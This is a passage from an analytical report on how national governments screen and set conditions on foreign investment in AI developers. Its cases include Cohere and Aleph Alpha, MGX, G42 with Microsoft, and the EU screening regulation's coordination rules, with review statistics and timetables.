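In April heise online's *AI Collaboration* reported that Cohere's head office would stay in Toronto, and judged that the Canadians would clearly be in charge. By September the plan was for two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin. Canada's October terms require Cohere to keep "its" Canadian headquarters, which allows the one in Berlin, much as the British commitment to maintain *a* headquarters of Ultra allowed another abroad. If Canada had asked for the sole headquarters, the two sets of terms would have conflicted.

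Germany also gets two of the top jobs. Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) announced that, on closing, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer would become chief operating officer of the combined company and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach would become chief research officer. No published term reserves the posts for Germans after Scheer and Weinbach leave.

Most of the remaining terms are minimums on separate quantities, so the company can meet them all as long as it has the money. BetaKit reports that Cohere's latest funding round is C$7 billion, most of it now secured. The Canadian computing commitment would take C$1.7 billion of that, C$100 million more than the government's maximum contribution. If Germany wanted the same amount as well, roughly €1.1 billion, Cohere would still have about C$3.6 billion for everything else. These conditions are cumulative, so Cohere must build in two places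 even where one large site would be cheaper.

Jobs would be the first term to cause trouble in a bad year. The combined company will have just over 1,000 employees, about 200 of them from Aleph Alpha. Suppose Cohere had to cut 300 jobs in 2029 while it was still short of its Canadian target and Germany held it to its promise on jobs. It could make cuts in London, New York, Paris or Seoul, where neither government has asked for anything. If those offices could not absorb all the cuts, it would have to fall further behind its Canadian target or break its promise to Germany.

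The hardest question in the invented deal between countries A and B, where to keep the data and the models, has been easy here because Cohere's customers run their own copies of the models. A German ministry and a Canadian bank can each have one. HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* reports that Solomon told CTV News that Canadians' sensitive data would stay in Canada under Canadian law. German customers can use STACKIT, which belongs to Schwarz Group, the owner of Lidl. A developer whose business depended on keeping its weights secret could not so easily satisfy both governments by allowing a copy in each country.

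Because of Schwarz, the German government has also not had to ask for much. The group was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, is investing €500 million in the combined company, and will provide the combined company's computing through STACKIT. German hosting is therefore part of a commercial contract with an investor that profits from it. Such a contract may be more reliable than a promise to a ministry, but only as long as it is profitable for Schwarz.

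### The rights nobody has described

The September announcement promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", but described them only as oversight mechanisms that strengthen operational control, accountability and compliance in both countries. It did not specify who holds these powers or what would trigger them. When the €1 stake became public in November, the German digital ministry similarly referred to "concrete governance guarantees" to protect digital sovereignty. The safeguards and the guarantees are probably the same thing. If so, Germany negotiated its rights before the companies signed, and the finance ministry's approval two months later was a formality.

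The wording matters because special rights can range from an observer's seat to a veto over any sale. With a golden share like the American one in U.S. Steel, Germany could block a decision that the Canadian government had approved. It is also unclear how much control Canada has. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* quotes Solomon as saying that the investment gives Canada "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", but the government has not disclosed its percentage. At the C$36 billion valuation that CTV reported, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4%, which gives little control unless the shares carry extra rights.

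The two governments also have different kinds of leverage. Canada can withhold the next instalment if Cohere falls behind, but only until it makes the last payment. Germany has no instalments to withhold, so its leverage comes from its special rights, which may well last longer, and from its public sector's spending. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, cited access to European authorities as one reason for the merger. The 2027 German federal budget has a secret €4 billion line for state shareholdings, and parliamentary sources told Spiegel that it could pay for a larger stake in Cohere, according to the German-language report *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*. Other reports had linked the money to Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. If Germany invested as much as Canada, Canada would no longer be the larger state shareholder and might ask for new terms of its own.

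Ministers' support for the deal seems to have made up for the lack of formal coordination between the authorities. Canada and Germany have published no joint list of terms. Canada negotiated through the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that manages government assets, and Germany through its digital and finance ministries. In April heise found no standard rules for the "sovereignty" that everyone on stage had promised. The terms were compatible anyway, partly because each minister had publicly praised the deal before settling the details and would have been embarrassed to see it fail. Future ministers will not have that motive and will have only the written terms to rely on.

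There is a selection effect here too, because ministers do not announce deals that collapsed when two governments wanted incompatible things. The success of Cohere and Aleph Alpha so far shows that allies' terms can be compatible, but not how often they are.

### Abu Dhabi's stakes in American developers

MGX is an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI. Its founding partners were Mubadala, a state investment fund, and G42, the AI company. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, who also chairs G42. It joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, xAI's $6 billion round that December, and Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. It therefore holds shares in three competing frontier developers. (The xAI holding has since become part of a larger company, because SpaceX bought xAI in February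 2026.)

The sizes of these stakes are not public, but MGX cannot have bought more in either round than all the investors bought together. In Anthropic's round, which valued the company at $380 billion including the new money, that total was 7.9%. MGX was one of seven lead investors, and there were many smaller ones. If it supplied a tenth of the money, it got about 0.8% of the company. OpenAI sold about 4.2% in its 2024 round, at a valuation of $157 billion.

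Stakes of this size fall outside CFIUS's powers unless they bring the board, information or decision rights described earlier. MGX is not publicly known to hold any of these rights in the three developers, although one of its executives sits on the board of TikTok's American joint venture, an arrangement that President Trump approved himself. Information rights deserve the most attention, because an investor that received technical briefings from three rivals would know more about the state of the field than any of them.

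Some developers set limits on investors before any government does. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company linked to Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares, which carried no votes. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would now seek money from the Gulf. He wanted a narrow financial investment, but acknowledged that investors who might also fund later rounds gain some soft power over a company. This influence does not depend on votes, so no share class can remove it. It is also hard for CFIUS to review, because the prospect of investing more is not itself an acquisition.

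### What G42's stake in Cerebras shows about non-voting shares

G42 tried to take its investment in the chipmaker Cerebras out of CFIUS's jurisdiction by switching from voting to non-voting shares. Cerebras filed to go public at the end of September 2024, but CFIUS did not clear the investment until six months later.

The change in share class therefore saved little time. The companies had already filed a notice, and a buyer of Cerebras's shares would have wanted the question of jurisdiction settled, because CFIUS can reopen a deal it has not cleared. An unresolved dispute is also hard to explain in a prospectus. Non-voting shares help most when the parties choose them at the start and never need to file.

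They also did not affect the closer connection, G42's role as a customer. G42 had supplied most of Cerebras's revenue, and a foreign customer needs no CFIUS clearance to place an order. The US government could control that relationship through the export licence for the chips, which applies to customers whether or not they own shares. For a frontier developer with a large Gulf customer, export law would likewise matter more than the investor's 0.8% stake.

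### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Although the money came from the United States, the American side also set most of the conditions, because G42 needed a reliable supply of advanced American chips, which only Washington could allow.

The pressure had begun earlier. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 over its links to Chinese companies. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times that it could not work with both sides, and in February he said that G42 had sold its holdings in China. G42 also agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and, as noted earlier, to sign a national security agreement with the United States.

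Microsoft and G42 then wrote many of the detailed terms into a contract between themselves, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in close consultation with both governments. It covers security, compliance with export rules and responsible use of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. He told Reuters in May 2024 that G42 would have to check who its customers were and keep Chinese companies from training models on the equipment, and that Microsoft could seek penalties through arbitration in London. For a later phase, which might put model weights in the UAE, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted physical access. In the invented deal, A similarly allows a copy of the weights in B under A's own guard.

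The UAE published no list of demands, but what it received is a fair guide to what it wanted:

- G42 got Microsoft's capital, and would run its AI services on Microsoft's Azure cloud.
- The two companies promised a $1 billion fund for developers.
- Microsoft expanded its data centres in the country, and by late 2025 it had American licences to ship tens of thousands of advanced chips there.
- In 2025 Abu Dhabi's government also agreed with Microsoft and G42's cloud business to build a "sovereign" cloud for its own data.

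The American and Emirati terms could all be met at once because the United States wanted to decide who may use the chips, while the UAE wanted its data kept at home and the computing nearby. The terms would conflict if American officials demanded customer records that Emirati law kept confidential. Officials might demand them because the customer checks are the part of the agreement that the United States most needs to verify.

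Washington's demands on G42 were incompatible with China's interests, because the company could not keep working with Huawei and also get Nvidia's best chips. G42 left the Chinese side, which it could do because no Chinese authority had the kind of hold on it that Beijing later had on Manus's founders.

### The dispute over the Gulf deals

In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president announced a plan for a vast AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In return for access to American chips, the UAE promised to tighten its rules against diverting them and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

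Critics, mainly Democrats in Congress such as Senator Elizabeth Warren, say that business interests may have softened the American terms. Their case is partisan, but its main facts come from newspapers. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, to make a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. The New York Times found that this was announced two weeks before the chip agreement, but found no evidence that one deal had been offered in exchange for the other. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The Democrats argue that the government cannot credibly set conditions for an investor who is also paying the President's family.

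The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Trump said his sons handled the business. World Liberty said neither Trump nor his envoy Steve Witkoff, whose family also has a share in the company, took part in the sale. The administration also defends the chip agreement itself. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, argued that Huawei would sell to the Gulf if the United States refused to, and that chips in large data centres are easy to count and hard to smuggle.

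The timing does not prove there was a bargain, and Republicans such as Gallagher shared the concern about G42's links with China. But the dispute points to a weakness in relying on political goodwill. The agreements' full terms are secret, so outsiders cannot compare what Washington asked of the UAE before and after the payments. A later president who distrusts the agreements could tighten the licences, and once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, its committees can demand the documents. An investor that relied on a president's word has less protection than one with written clearance from CFIUS, and the Treasury's planned fast track for trusted investors would not by itself change that.

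### Selling the company later

A company's promises to its home government can help it in its dealings with that government. G42's break with China in 2024 was the basis for the 2025 chip licences. Such promises are more of a burden when the company wants to deal with somebody else, and Cohere will have made promises to two governments at once.

If an American company bid for Cohere in 2031, Canada could review the bid under the Investment Canada Act, and Germany could screen the purchase of the German business and might have a veto through its special rights. Both governments have invested in Cohere to reduce their dependence on American suppliers, so both would probably refuse. Under the overlap test, they would then have nothing to settle between themselves.

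A bid from a company in one of the two home countries would be more awkward. Schwarz is a plausible buyer because it already has a large stake and runs the cloud service. Berlin would have little reason to object, but Ottawa would be asked to let its national champion become a German company and might insist on majority Canadian ownership. If Berlin had also used its special rights to require European ownership, only an owner that counted as both Canadian and European could satisfy both governments.

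Cohere's growth is also increasing the number of governments that could have a say in its sale. In November it completed its purchases of Aisle, a cybersecurity company whose Prague office is to become its global centre for that work, and of Cubic, a code-review company based in London. Because each EU member state decides for itself, a foreign buyer in 2031 could need approval from the Czech government as well as the German one, and might also have to notify the UK government. Each of these governments could ask for local jobs and research, as Canada and Germany have done.

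Instead of buying Cohere, a company could license its models and hire its researchers, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Cohere would still be incorporated in Canada and headquartered in Toronto, as Canada's published terms require. The job and computing targets would be harder to meet without those researchers, but they run only to 2030. None of the published terms would keep the models or the know-how in Canada.

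## How much do several reviews cost a deal?

Every government that reviews a deal can add delay, expense and uncertainty. The parties usually can't combine their businesses while they wait for an answer, and each filing takes up managers' time and adds to legal fees. Until the last government decides, neither side knows whether the deal will close, when, or on what terms. If a government attaches conditions, the company pays to comply for as long as they last. Officials also have to read every filing, including those for harmless deals, and then check that companies keep their promises.

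Waiting is especially expensive when the target is growing fast. Manus's annual recurring revenue roughly quadrupled in the six months after Meta bought it. Sellers who had agreed a price in December and were still waiting for approval in June would have had good reason to ask for more money or walk away. The buyer also has to keep its money ready. If it borrows $2 billion at 6% and earns 4% on the cash, each month of waiting costs it about $3.3 million.

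### The official figures

The latest American and EU figures cover 2025, and the latest British ones cover the year to March 2026. The table's American figures come from the annual report of CFIUS, its EU figures from A&O Shearman's *FDI Screening Reaches EU-wide Coverage As Cooperation Activity Hits Record High* (2026), which summarises the European Commission's report, and its British figures from Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

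| | United States | EU member states | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 207 full notices, 140 short declarations | 4,773 | 1,324 notifications |
| Closer examination | 114 notices | 38% of cases | 60 deals |
| Cleared without conditions | 83% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Cleared with conditions | 10% | 9% | 8 deals |
| Prohibited | 1% (2 deals) | 1% | 1 deal |
| Withdrawn or abandoned | 6% | 3% | Not in these figures |
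| Time taken | Median 45 days, or 91 with an investigation | Commission's own step: 15 days in 88% of cases | Median 122 working days where ministers issue an order |

The American percentages are recalculated per deal, because CFIUS counts notices. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and refiled 51 of those 61, in most cases to gain time to consider CFIUS's terms. Subtracting the 51 refiled notices leaves 156 deals. CFIUS cleared 15 of them under an agreement with the parties, which is 7% of notices but 10% of deals. Clifford Chance (2026) likewise warns that CFIUS imposes conditions on deals and blocks them more often than the raw statistics suggest. However, CFIUS cleared another 92 deals on the basis of short declarations, and including those would lower the share with conditions to 6%.

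Jones Day's *Beware Of FDI Screening* (2026) appears to overstate the number of EU deals approved with conditions. It puts the number at more than 430, which is 9% of all 4,773 cases. But Eversheds Sutherland's *FDI In Europe* (2026) gives the 9% as a share of formally screened cases that reached a decision. Authorities formally screened only about 1,800 cases, so the true number is probably nearer 160. The rate also varies widely by country. According to Jones Day, 49% of French decisions carry conditions, so a foreign buyer of a Paris laboratory has a roughly even chance of facing them.

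British ministers intervene in a tiny share of cases, partly because the law requires notification of so many ordinary deals. Buyers with British links made 72% of accepted notifications. Intervention is more likely once ministers call a deal in for a full assessment, with roughly one final order for every seven call-ins.

The times in the table are shorter than many companies' actual waits. CFIUS leaves out the days when lapses in government funding stopped its clock, more than 120 between October 2025 and April 2026. It also times each notice separately, so a company that refiles after a full investigation can wait another 90 days. In Britain, only 99 of the median 122 working days counted towards the legal limits, because the clock stops whenever officials ask for information. Officials also took about 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven a year earlier. The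 EU's 15 days cover only the Commission's part of the process, and Jones Day says French reviews involving conditions often take four to five months.

None of these figures covers frontier AI developers alone. CFIUS sorts deals by industry code, and a developer could appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research, which together accounted for 52 notices in 2025. Britain comes closest, with call-ins counted by sensitive field. Officials called in deals in every field except synthetic biology, so at least one concerned AI, but AI is not among the fields that Clifford Chance lists for the nine final orders. In the EU, information and communication companies accounted for 19% of the cases that member states notified to the Commission and 19% of those it examined in depth, so a notified deal in that sector was about as likely as any other to get a closer look.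 An AI laboratory would probably attract more attention than the average software company, but the EU category is too broad to test this.

The totals also leave out deals that nobody proposed. A buyer who expects a refusal may never make an offer, so governments could deter many purchases while prohibiting only 1%. CFIUS does look for deals that companies did not report. In 2025 it identified thousands of candidates, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

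### Filing in several countries

The EU's experience is the best evidence on deals that several governments review at once. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which led to the new screening regulation, drew on an evaluation of the 2019 rules. In the proposal, the Commission concluded that notifications involving the same business in several member states had been "challenging" and had caused inefficiency for investors, target companies and authorities.

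Mismatched national procedures are part of the difficulty. The European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025) found noticeable differences in deadlines, sectors covered and what the parties must file. Member states also differ on when formal screening begins, which is when they must notify the Commission and one another. If one state starts formal screening on the day of filing and another only after a preliminary check, their reviews of the same deal start weeks apart, and they may raise questions at different times.

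Deals that face several reviews are becoming more common. A&O Shearman reports that 27% of the 667 notifications under the EU's cooperation system in 2025 concerned deals under review in two or more member states, up from 19% of 477 a year earlier. That is about 180 notifications, twice as many as in 2024. Each state notifies separately, so these deals produce at least two notifications each, and the 180 cover at most about 90 deals.

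A company may need to make filings in countries where it has no local business. Jones Day notes that in Italy and the United Kingdom, contracts with local customers can be enough to require a filing in some sectors. This could matter a good deal to AI developers, which often sell online to customers in dozens of countries.

Companies also file when they may not need to, because the penalties for failing to file are high. Belgium can fine an investor 10–30% of the deal's value, while France and Italy can fine up to twice the investment. Even excluding Sweden, which receives exceptionally many filings, 35% of notifications in the EU turned out to be outside the rules. National caseloads grew 52% in 2025 while foreign acquisitions grew only 4%, a difference Eversheds Sutherland attributes to broader rules and more cautious filing. British officials are more lenient about missed filings, and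 imposed no fines for the 42 possible offences they identified in the latest year.

A precautionary filing takes up the parties' money and time, and draws officials away from riskier cases. The expense is proportionally greatest for small investments. If the legal work on one filing costs €100,000 (an invented figure), that is 1% of a €10 million investment but 0.01% of a €1 billion one. About a quarter of the deals notified under the EU system were worth less than €10 million. A start-up that raises money from foreign funds in several small rounds could therefore pay proportionally far more than an established developer.

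### Do reviews put buyers off?

EU countries handled 1,444 cases in 2022 and 4,773 in 2025, more than three times as many. The number of foreign acquisitions fell by 15% in 2023, then rose by 2.7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, leaving it about 9% below its 2022 level. The fall could reflect a modest deterrent effect, but war, trade tensions and wider economic uncertainty could explain it just as well.

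A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. In Ireland, foreign acquisitions fell by 26% in 2024, but screening began only on 6 January 2025. If it had started a year earlier, it would have seemed to cause the fall. Some buyers may have held back because they knew the law was coming, though others had a reason to close before it started. In Sweden, by contrast, foreign investors started 22% more new projects in 2024, the first full year of a screening law with an unusually broad duty to notify.

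A fairer test would compare the same industry in countries that introduced screening and countries that hadn't yet done so, before and after the change. EU countries adopted their laws in different years, which makes this comparison possible. The test would also check whether domestic acquisitions changed in the same way, since most screening laws don't cover them. However, governments tend to add industries to their lists when foreign interest in them is rising, and that rise could hide a deterrent effect. Counting acquisitions would also miss cases where a company sold for less because the highest bidder stayed away.

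The effect on start-up funding is even harder to measure. If a foreign fund declines to invest and a domestic one replaces it on worse terms, the start-up still raises its money, so the loss doesn't show in the funding totals. There are also too few frontier developers for this kind of statistical comparison to be very informative about them.

### A timetable for three governments

Suppose a Japanese group wants to buy a developer with laboratories in San Francisco, London and Toronto. It could file in the three countries one after another, or in all three on the same day. The table compares a deal that every government clears at the first stage with one that every government examines for the full period. It uses the legal time limits described earlier, converted to calendar days and without extensions.

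| | First stage only | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 days | 90 days |
| United Kingdom | 42 days | 147 days |
| Canada | 45 days | 200 days |
| One after another | 132 days | 437 days |
| All together | 45 days | 200 days |

Filing with all three governments at once saves 237 days, or nearly eight months, in the slow case. The total delay then depends on the slowest review, so adding a fourth government with a shorter limit would not lengthen it, though it would add legal fees and possibly another set of conditions.

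Actual reviews take longer than this. British cases that ended in an order took a median of about 171 calendar days, against a legal limit of 147. In the United States, a company that refiled once with CFIUS could wait 180 days. Both periods are still shorter than Canada's 200 days.

One review can also delay another. Suppose the British government approves the purchase on day 147, but only if the buyer changes who holds the voting shares. CFIUS notes that a material change in a deal's terms can require a new notice. A new 90-day review in Washington would end on day 237, even though everybody filed on time. Jones Day advises parties to allow for this kind of delay in the purchase agreement's long-stop date, after which either side can usually withdraw. In this example, a date six months after signing would be too early even without the refiling.

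Filing in one country at a time has the small advantage that if one government refuses, the parties save the cost of the remaining filings. With a 10% chance of refusal at each stage, they would make 2.71 filings on average instead of three. This saves less than a third of a filing but could delay the deal by up to eight months.

Filing together doesn't resolve incompatible conditions. Suppose the United States requires the team that trains the developer's models to work only in California, while Canada requires the same team to stay in Toronto. If the buyer filed first in Washington, then in London and finally in Ottawa, it might not learn of the conflict until day 437. If it filed in all three at once, it would find out by day 200 and waste less money, but it still couldn't meet both conditions.

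### The odds of three approvals

Suppose three governments each clear 90% of deals like this one, and each decides independently. The chance that all three clear the deal is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With five governments, it is 59%.

The official figures imply better odds for ordinary deals. In the EU, 96% of decided cases were approved, with or without conditions. At that rate, a deal facing three independent reviews would pass all of them 88% of the time. But only 87% of cases were approved without conditions, so a deal would pass all three reviews unconditionally about 66% of the time. Roughly one deal in three would meet a condition, a refusal or a withdrawal. The odds are probably worse for a frontier developer, because these averages include many companies of little strategic interest.

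In practice, governments' decisions are correlated, because they examine the same buyer and technology and allies exchange information about both. If a buyer's links to a foreign army worry Washington, they will probably worry London too. When governments tend to refuse the same deals, more deals pass all the reviews. The chance of three approvals would be 90% if all three governments refused the same 10% of deals, and 70% if their refusals never overlapped. The 73% figure, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range.

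A deal's odds of approval can be much lower when the governments reviewing it are rivals, because terms that reassure one may alarm the other. Suppose each government clears half of the deals it reviews, but one clears only deals that move a company's research to its own territory, and the other clears only deals that keep the research out of its rival's territory. Each government would look fairly open judging by its approval rate, but no deal would pass both reviews.

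### The cost after approval

At the rate CFIUS ended them in 2025, its agreements and sets of conditions would last about ten years on average. It ended 23 during the year and was still monitoring 234 at the end of it. AI developers release new models every few months, so they could be bound for most of that time by terms written for much older products.

Typical American terms require a company to appoint a government-approved security officer, pay for independent audits and report every year. Some also require permission before foreign nationals visit, or restrict communication between the foreign owner and the American business. Restrictions on communication can cost more than the audits, because a buyer that wanted the two research teams to work together may lose much of what it paid for.

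A developer under conditions from two governments may have to pay one auditor for Washington and another for London. Notification duties also add delay. British orders can require a company to tell the government before it takes certain actions, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026), and CFIUS can require its non-objection before a company changes where it stores data. A developer under both kinds of term would have to wait for the slower government each time it wanted to move its data to a new site. The parties can't avoid this delay by filing early, because they don't know at closing which moves the company will want to make.

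Supervision also takes work from the authorities. CFIUS agencies made 40 site visits in 2025. At that rate, they would visit each of the 234 arrangements about once every six years. They also rely on reports and outside auditors, but if a government adds conditions faster than it adds inspectors, it will know less and less about whether companies obey them. Dechert expects the Trump administration to favour narrower and simpler terms, including letters of assurance in place of long agreements, which would reduce the work for both companies and authorities.

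### What the burden buys

A second review can catch a risk that the first one missed. Suppose any one authority notices a dangerous buyer 70% of the time. If the authorities work independently, at least one of two would notice the buyer 91% of the time, and at least one of three about 97%. But if all three rely on the same intelligence and ask the same questions, they will tend to miss the same buyers, and the third review will add little. Reviews that rarely disagree are easier for companies to pass, but they add less protection.

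Some official evidence suggests that extra reviewers help. The European Commission said in its 2024 proposal that cooperation between member states had played a major role in identifying and addressing risky investments that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. By then the authorities had reviewed more than 1,100 deals together. The Commission was judging a system it helps to run, and confidentiality makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. But member states do seem to have useful information to give each other. In 2025 they commented on about 6% of the cases notified under the system, twice the 2024 rate.

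Some of the burden is deliberate, such as the wait before closing and the audits a government requires because it doesn't want to rely on the company's word. Other burdens do little for security, such as filings for deals outside the rules, reporting the same facts on different forms, and weeks in which a funding dispute pauses the review deadline. Governments could cut those without letting a risky buyer through.

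High filing costs can make a country less safe by discouraging companies from filing. Suirui, for example, reportedly worried about the expense of notifying CFIUS when it bought Jupiter. A cheap, quick procedure for small deals might have brought the purchase to the committee's attention in 2020, before Suirui owned the company.

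## Does it help when governments coordinate their conditions?

Governments coordinate their conditions by discussing them with one another to make the terms compatible, though each government still decides for itself. These discussions can reveal conflicts that no government could see from its own terms alone. Suppose France, Germany and Spain each plan to approve the purchase of an AI developer on condition that it reserve 40% of its computing capacity for that country's ministries in an emergency. The developer could meet any one of these conditions, but together they claim 120% of its capacity. If the three authorities compare drafts before issuing their decisions, they can settle on 30% each, leaving 10% for other users.

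The most developed rule for such discussions is Article 7 of the European Union's screening regulation, which applies from January 2028. It covers multi-country transactions, meaning investments that two or more member states screen.

### Article 7, step by step

Under the final text, the buyer must try to file in every member state concerned on the same day, and each filing must refer to the others. The Commission had proposed requiring same-day filing, and Parliament wanted all the filings within three days of the first. Even so, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026), expects that the new procedure may make it harder for buyers to stagger their filings, for example to win an easy approval first.

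Filing on one day does not start all the clocks together, because each authority's 45 days begin only when it deems the file complete.

The authorities then discuss whether they must notify the Commission and the other member states of the deal. The Commission can join the discussion if a member state asks. For a developer covered by the regulation, the authorities must notify if the buyer is controlled by a foreign government, is under EU sanctions or has seriously broken earlier conditions. They must also notify if they open an in-depth investigation and the developer has a subsidiary in another member state. The states must try to send their notifications on the same day. The table shows the deadlines that follow, assuming that the files are complete on day 0 and that nobody asks for more information.

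| Latest day for each step | Buyer controlled by a foreign government | Other buyer, in-depth investigation |
|---|---|---|
| States notify the deal | 15 | 45 |
| Other states announce that they will comment | 30 | 60 |
| Other states send their comments | 35 | 65 |
| Commission announces that it will give an opinion | 35 | 65 |
| Commission sends its opinion | 45 | 75 |

Once a request for more information has been answered, other states have 15 days to comment and the Commission has 25. The reviewing states normally can't decide until these deadlines have passed.

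Throughout, the states must coordinate closely and try to align their timing, including the dates of their decisions. "Where appropriate", they must also discuss whether the decisions are compatible and deal adequately with the risks. Recital 31, part of the preamble, omits "where appropriate" for approvals with conditions, so states that intend to impose conditions should discuss whether their decisions are compatible. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

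The Commission can help the states converge. Its opinion may propose conditions under Article 8(4), so it could send France, Germany and Spain the same draft conditions. If a state or the Commission has commented and asks for a meeting, Article 12 obliges the reviewing state to hold one and to invite the other states that notified the deal. Within seven days after its decision takes effect, the reviewing state must send them the operative part and its main reasons, including why it disagreed with any advice.

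After a deal is approved, Article 14(6) covers conditions that bind a company in another member state. If Germany's approval requires a laboratory in Paris to keep access logs, German officials have no authority to inspect the laboratory, but the two states must try to cooperate on monitoring and enforcement as far as their national laws allow. Article 18 sets up a shared database, due by July 2027, which will record whether each notified deal was approved, approved with conditions, prohibited or withdrawn. States may add cases in which an investor seriously broke its conditions, but they don't have to upload the conditions. An official in Madrid could therefore see that Italy had imposed terms on a buyer but might have to ask Italian officials what they were.

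### What the procedure leaves open

Article 7 gives officials several chances to notice a conflict but doesn't oblige them to resolve it. Suppose France wants a developer's weights to stay in France and Germany wants a copy in Germany. If neither gives way, each can adopt its own decision, leaving the buyer with two approvals whose conditions it can't meet together. The buyer can comment on each state's draft decision but has no right to attend the discussion between the states, even though its engineers may know best which compromises would work.

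The company might then go to court. The regulation treats prohibition as a last resort, and two incompatible sets of conditions have much the same effect as a prohibition, so a buyer could argue that at least one government had gone further than the law permits. Nobody has tested this argument, and judges tend to defer to governments on security.

The in-depth phase also has no fixed time limit, so decision dates can slip. If France and Germany are ready on day 90 but Spain needs until day 200, aligning their decisions means the first two wait. The wait harms the buyer less than it seems to, because the buyer can't close the whole deal until Spain approves, and France and Germany can adjust their terms in the meantime.

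The duties also apply only within the EU. Under Article 22, member states and the Commission "may cooperate" with authorities elsewhere. For a developer with an American parent and a London laboratory, the hardest terms to reconcile could come from CFIUS or British ministers, and Article 7 doesn't require anybody to consult them. A 2018 US reform does let CFIUS share companies' confidential information with allied governments for national security purposes.

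In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, A&O Shearman expects "substantial differentiation" between countries' rules to continue, alongside a more structured process.

### Should the Commission have had the last word?

The European Parliament announced that its members voted in May 2025, by 378 to 173 with 24 abstentions, for a version that would let the Commission settle disagreements by overruling a national authority. Raphaël Glucksmann, the French Socialist who led the work, called the existing system fragmented, costly for investors and not effective enough against risks.

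The amendments, published in the European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026), set out how this would have worked:

- The reviewing state would send its draft decision to the Commission and to any states that had commented.
- If one of them objected that a draft approval didn't deal with the risks, the state would suspend its review and hand over its documents.
- The Commission would either accept the draft, approve the deal on its own conditions or prohibit it. If it imposed conditions or a prohibition, the national review would end.

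Parliament's main argument was that a purchase in one country can endanger others, so the host country should not decide disputes about that danger alone. It added that national authorities struggle to investigate beyond their borders, for instance when a target's most important customers are in another member state.

The power would have applied only when governments disagreed, not to every multi-country deal. A state could have objected that another state's approval was too weak, but not that its conditions were too strict or were incompatible with the objecting state's own. In the dispute over the weights, Germany could have asked the Commission to step in only by arguing that the French terms left a risk uncovered. The Commission could then have written conditions that worked in both countries, but a company facing strict, conflicting conditions from two governments could not have started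 the process itself.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, insisted on deciding for themselves. The EU treaties make national security each member state's sole responsibility, as the European Commission had acknowledged in its proposal. Governments also answer to voters if an approved buyer later spies on a ministry. The ECR Group, a conservative bloc in Parliament, made a similar case and welcomed a final text that strengthened coordination but left the last decision to member states.

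The power to overrule governments also posed a practical difficulty. Parliament's own text would have let a state withhold information under the treaty article that protects essential security interests, so the Commission could have had to overrule a government without seeing the intelligence behind its decision. According to Agence Europe's *Member States want to keep control of foreign investment screening process*, the Commission reportedly indicated that it could manage without the power.

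The Council won this point in the December 2025 agreement, while Parliament got a longer list of sensitive sectors, according to Agence Europe's *Co-legislators agree on mechanism for foreign investment screening in EU*. A deeper obstacle, according to Wolters Kluwer, is that the EU has no agreed definition of a common security interest as distinct from a national one. Without one, an official in Brussels would have had no settled standard for choosing between the French and German terms.

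### Coordination in merger control

Nobody will use Article 7 before 2028, so the best evidence comes from competition authorities. They review mergers for harm to competition and have worked together for decades. The United States and the European Community signed a cooperation agreement in 1991.

Authorities' most important tool for coordinating is the waiver. They normally can't share the business secrets that companies give them, but a company can waive that protection so that two authorities can discuss the same documents. Companies have good reason to agree, since incompatible conditions (called "remedies" in competition law) would hurt them most. Authorities can also accept the same monitor, an independent firm that checks whether a company is keeping its promises and reports to each of them.

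The third tool is running reviews in parallel, which works only if every regulator keeps to the schedule. China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), can pause its reviews. Slaughter and May reports that SAMR paused its review of the merger between the agricultural traders Bunge and Viterra for more than 11 months and took more than 20 months in all.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the International Competition Network, a forum of competition authorities, published a joint review of such cooperation in 2021. Authorities told them that cooperation was valuable but still limited by legal restrictions on exchanging confidential information. The OECD had already recommended in 2014 that countries consider letting authorities exchange such information without the company's consent, subject to safeguards. The review relied mainly on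 authorities' accounts of their own work, so it is weaker evidence on whether companies saved time or money.

### Microsoft and Activision

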